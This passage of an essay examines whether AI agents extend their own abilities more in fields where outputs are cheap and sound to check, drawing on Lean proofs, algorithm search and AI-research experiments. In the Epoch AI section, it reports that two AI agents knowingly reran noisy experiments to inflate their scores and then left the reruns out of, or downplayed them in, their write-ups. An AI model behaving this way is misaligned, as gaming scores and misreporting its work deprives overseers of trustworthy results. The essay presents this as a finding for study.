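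But the self-filters finished ahead of the outside filters on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a similar benchmark, the self-filter came out ahead for one model, the outside filter for another and no filter at all for the other two. The outside filters were weak because none of them tested whether a program gave the right answer, though requiring programs to compile did raise the share of Qwen's accepted programs that ran to 89.8%. The experiment therefore can't show how the models would have done with an outside check on correctness.

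## Where checking is cheap and whether agents extend themselves more there

An outside check on correctness takes a fraction of a second in some fields and months in others. If agents can reliably keep only what they can check, they should build more skills of their own, and get more use out of them, in fields where checking is fast.

Wei makes a similar prediction about training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. According to NOTA6's Chinese commentary on the essay, *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (2026), Wei expects AI to master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. But the law concerns a model's weights, which an agent doesn't change when it writes skills for itself, so the law could hold even if no agent ever benefited from its own skill library.

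Wei gives five conditions for a task to be easy to verify. The task has objectively right and wrong answers, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the answers' real quality, and the scores can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. The second and third conditions concern how quickly answers can be checked, and the others concern how useful the results are.

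### Cost, soundness and coverage

The cost of a check is the time, money or expert attention each use takes. A check is sound if everything it passes meets the standard it tests. Its coverage is how much of what people want is included in that standard. A spelling checker costs little to run and is mostly sound, but its coverage is limited, so a letter with the wrong date can still pass. The tests that agents wrote for their Atari programs also cost little to run but covered little of what it takes to win.

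The cost of checking matters most when nearly all of an agent's proposals are bad. Suppose that each proposal costs $1 to write, one in fifty is good, and the check never errs. Finding a good proposal then takes 50 proposals and 50 checks on average, which costs about $50 in total if each check costs a cent and about $25,000 if each costs $500. A cheap screen can avoid much of this expense even if it is unreliable. If a one-cent screen passes every good proposal and a tenth of the bad ones, only about six of the fifty go on to the $500 check, and the total falls to about $3,000. Experienced researchers screen in this way when they judge which experiments are worth running.

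Soundness matters most when agents build on stored work many layers deep, as they do in mathematics.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model wrote a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the eleven-day run, reports that this version has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People wrote the one-line goal and sometimes commented on priorities. The agents wrote the rest, apart from 106 files that they adapted from two earlier projects.

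A checker with ordinary error rates could not have supported a structure of 29,511 theorems. If each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right and errors were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one, and for this the agents mostly relied on one another. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. The reviewers were copies of the same model, so this was self-verification, and some reviews were wrong. On the last day, a reviewer passed a false lemma after arguing through a case in words, and another agent found a counterexample by computing that case. Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma, so the mistake could have wasted work but could not have put a false result in the library.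 A true statement that is weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because Lean accepts a proof of it. For the final theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The developers have since fixed it. Anthropic's log lists two independent external checkers for the real proof, which reduces reliance on any one program.

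Checking the whole proof also took a fair amount of computing time. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem at Imperial College London, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that compiling the code took him nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib on a machine with 96 cores. The agents could work quickly because they didn't need to check the whole proof after each step. Their platform, Prove2Me, checked each theorem separately, assuming the statements it depended on. These checks couldn't establish that the theorems fitted together, for instance that no two relied on each other, so the whole proof had to be rechecked at the end.

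Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record. An easy, sound check can therefore correct the human literature as well as an agent's own errors. But people did more to direct the agents here than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows that the agents started from a blueprint that Axiom gave them.

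### What the agents reused

Writing a proof doesn't by itself extend an agent's abilities, but a lemma in the proof can if agents reuse it. A lemma works much like a function, because it takes objects that meet certain conditions and returns a conclusion about them. Ordinary skills often fail because an agent applies them where they don't work, and Lean prevents this for lemmas by checking their conditions at every use. An agent may still fail to find a useful lemma.

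The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in the Fermat run and used 97% of them in the final proof. That figure is weak evidence of reuse, because an agent that splits a theorem into four parts will use each part once by design. The log contains better evidence. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step that the team had expected to take weeks. The agent attributed this mostly to a proof it had written two days earlier, which already contained the hard part. Later that day, a reviewer noticed that another difficult-looking statement would follow in a few lines from two lemmas already in the library. Claude chose most of the log's excerpts from around important moments, so they show that reuse happened but not how often.

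Proved work also remained usable after a change of method. Anthropic's earlier attempts at the theorem failed, yet they supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate, which is roughly 700,000 lines. Lean could check whatever the earlier teams left behind, so nobody had to judge whether those teams had been competent.

Those failures count against the simplest version of the claim, however, because the agents already had a nearly perfect way to check their proofs. They were limited instead by organisation and retrieval. They lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving to Prove2Me solved the problem. The platform keeps a graph of which statements depend on which, and according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, contributors can search it in plain language to find existing results instead of proving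 them again.

In a second experiment, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved the theorem again without Prove2Me or a researcher to guide them. One lead agent divided the work among the other 999, which shared notes and claimed tasks through an ordinary database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first experiment, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

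The second team received 47 lemmas that the first had proved, along with a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and a one-sentence sketch of the proof. The speed-up may not be due to the agents' earlier work. The lemmas make up less than 0.2% of the first proof's theorems, the researchers supplied them, and the model, team size and tools also changed. An otherwise identical run without the lemmas would show what they contributed.

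Agents don't automatically leave a good library behind, either. The first proof contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas local to individual files, around 18 for each main theorem, and Anthropic acknowledges the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents something closer to a lasting tool, a 16-million-line library of algebraic geometry whose definitions and theorems people and agents can import into new proofs. How much it extends agents' abilities depends on whether they prove new theorems faster with it.

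### Programs that a score can rank

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. A user supplies a starting program and a second program to score replacements. Language models propose edits, the system runs and scores each edited version, and a database keeps promising ones as material for later proposals. One search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needs 49. Anyone can check the result by expanding the formulas, which takes little computation and proves it correct for all such matrices.

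Most of what such a system stores is useful only for the problem at hand, so the database is closer to a record of one search than to a skill library. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, did once find faster code for a step in training Gemini. That cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, a small speedup in the production of the system's successors. People still choose the problems and write the scoring programs, since a scoring program doesn't determine which problem to work on next.

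Ordinary software has checks that are nearly as easy to run but cover less. A test suite runs in seconds or minutes but checks only what its tests cover. Models are still very good at tasks that come with tests. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Import AI, reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench's real software issues. It also reports that developers increasingly use AI to write tests and check code. This makes checking even easier, but it makes the checks less independent of the system they check.

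An agent that already solves 93.9% of a benchmark can gain at most 6.1 percentage points from anything it stores. This limit may help explain why human-written skills on SkillsBench added only 11.6 points in software engineering, compared with 28.8 in natural science. Testing whether agents extend themselves more where checking is easy requires comparing how much they gain from what they store, and those gains can be smaller in fields where models already do well.

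### Research that needs an experiment

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which checking an idea takes much more computing. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a language model. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

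Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training and for parts of the gain that fell outside the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The agents could measure the performance of every model they trained, but each measurement used up part of a fixed budget, and results varied between nearly identical runs. Both agents exploited this variation by repeating runs and reporting the better results, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Keeping the best of several noisy scores can make a useless method look good, and it can cause the same error in a gate that relies on validation scores. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in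 passing.

Better checks would have shown which methods were useless but, as in the Pong runs, would not have produced a good one. More accurate measurements might still have helped indirectly, by leading the agents to abandon useless methods while they had budget left.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. If its implementation was sound, it wrongly rejected a method that works. If the implementation had a bug, the experiments correctly showed that the code failed but were misleading about the method. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them.

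Some research questions have no score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) notes that most evaluations of AI research cover only narrow tasks with verifiable results, and presents two case studies of broader work. In these studies, by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The check was the judgement of specialists who already knew the problem, and few agents could consult such people even once, let alone after every attempt.

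Yet AI does seem to be speeding up AI research as a whole. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's models accelerate the company's own work. It estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

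These findings are compatible with the failures above. Agents at a company work alongside people who can choose the questions and reject bad results, and much of the work is programming or improving a number that a computer can measure. Part of METR's estimate also relies on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and so mainly measures progress on tasks that are easy to grade. The findings still weigh against the idea that weak checking prevents agents from contributing anything to research.

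### The pattern and three other explanations

The table compares the fields. The entry for web tasks comes from the SkillWeaver experiments, and the entry for factual questions comes from experiments in which models sorted their own answers to trivia questions.

| Field | Usual check | Cost, soundness and coverage | What agents built and kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean | Cheap per step and almost perfectly sound, but someone must choose the right statement | Tens of thousands of lemmas, some of them reused | Complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days |
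| Algorithm search | A scoring program | Usually cheap, with coverage that depends on the score | Better programs, mostly for one problem | 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications |
| Software | Test suites | Cheap, with gaps in coverage | Editing tools, skills and tests | Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 14.2% to 28.9% on unseen tasks |
| Web tasks | Browser state and a model's verdict | Cheap, but often unsound on whether the task succeeded | Functions for using a site | SkillWeaver's GPT-4o rose from 22.6% to 29.8% |
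| Factual questions | The model's own memory | Cheap and unreliable | No lasting skills | Sorting answers added less than a point |
| Open-ended research | Experiments and expert judgement | Expensive and noisy, with uncertain coverage | Training methods of little or no value | At most 15% of a human method's gain |

The order of the six fields broadly fits the prediction. Agents have built furthest on their own earlier work in formal proof, where checks are most reliable, and have kept the least of value in open-ended research. Ease of checking alone predicts little, since asking a model whether it remembers a fact correctly takes very little compute but achieves almost nothing. But the comparison covers only six fields, the results use different measures, and at least three other differences between the fields could produce the same order.

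The first is training. Developers can reward a model automatically wherever a computer can grade its answers, so models get the most practice in those fields. The skills they write there are then better even before a gate filters them. In the earlier worked example, the share of good skills in the library fell from 64% to 23% when proposals got worse and the checker stayed the same. Two fields with identical gates could therefore have very different libraries because developers had trained the model for only one of them. The sudoku results suggest the same thing, since most models gained little from judging their own answers even though a short program could check the puzzles perfectly.

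Success is also easier to see where results are easy to check. Anyone with a large enough computer can confirm the Fermat proof, but Owen and Bye had to examine the agents' research claims one by one. Studies of research are therefore small. Epoch's compared agents with a single human invention, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes shape the training of the models they measure. When they graded AI on Epoch's real work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, to the standards they apply to people, the two leading models scored 65% on average. Agents may well have built useful skills for this kind of work that no one has measured.

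The third difference is pretraining. Mathematics and programming have enormous written records, and the Fermat agents relied heavily on the mathematical one. In the log, they recall particular propositions from papers by Wiles and Kenneth Ribet and work out why each condition was there. Buzzard believes that the formal proof follows the early literature and adds no new mathematics. Epoch deliberately excluded the known solution from its task, so comparing it with the Fermat run can't separate the effect of a resource-intensive check from that of an unfamiliar answer.

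Pretraining can't explain the whole difference, though. Models that had probably read about SDPO still failed to match it, so the resources that experiments require, weak engineering or both may also contribute. Agents can also use proof checkers on unfamiliar problems. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. It adds that Claude seems to test its hypotheses with partly finished Lean proofs while working on new results, much as it does with numerical simulations.

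### Comparisons that would separate them

Researchers could hold training and pretraining constant by making the check worse within one field. For example, the same agents could build libraries for the same set of theorems under three conditions. In the first, they would use Lean freely. In the second, they could call it only a few times a day, and in the third, they would admit lemmas based on a model's review. The researchers would then use Lean to count how many new theorems the agents could prove with each library. A large difference between the first two conditions would show that access to the check matters, and a large difference between the first and third would show that its soundness does.

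The opposite change would be informative in research. Each measurement used up some of the budget of Epoch's agents. If the researchers instead gave the agents accurate scores, averaged over many repeated runs, without drawing on that budget, the agents could no longer benefit from lucky scores and could test many more ideas. If their results still stayed near 15% of the human gain, that would suggest the main limit is ideas or engineering.

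To separate the effect of easy checking from that of practice and prior knowledge, researchers need a field that is easy to check and completely new to the agents. They could invent a small programming language or formal game that has a fast, exact checker and resembles nothing in the training data. If easy checking is what matters, agents should be able to build a useful library there from a low starting point. If training matters more, they should do about as badly as they do in fields with poor checks. The experiment would also need a second group that works in the same language or game but has only a model's verdicts to check its work, because a low starting point leaves more room for improvement with either kind of check.

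Unequal measurement is harder to remove. Specialists could grade a random sample of attempts from every field, including failed proofs and failed research, by the same slow procedure. That would be expensive, but it would count useful work that automatic scores miss and keep readers from mistaking the successes that companies choose to announce for typical results.

Comparing tasks within a single field would take less work. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Other raters who hadn't seen those scores could judge how much effort each task's available checks take, how sound and complete those checks are, how well training data covers the task, and whether developers can reward it automatically. If automation still followed the quality of the checks among tasks that were similar in the last two respects,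 easy checking would be a more convincing explanation. But the ratings measure what AI can do rather than what it has built for itself, so researchers would also have to run agents on the tasks with and without their own stored skills.
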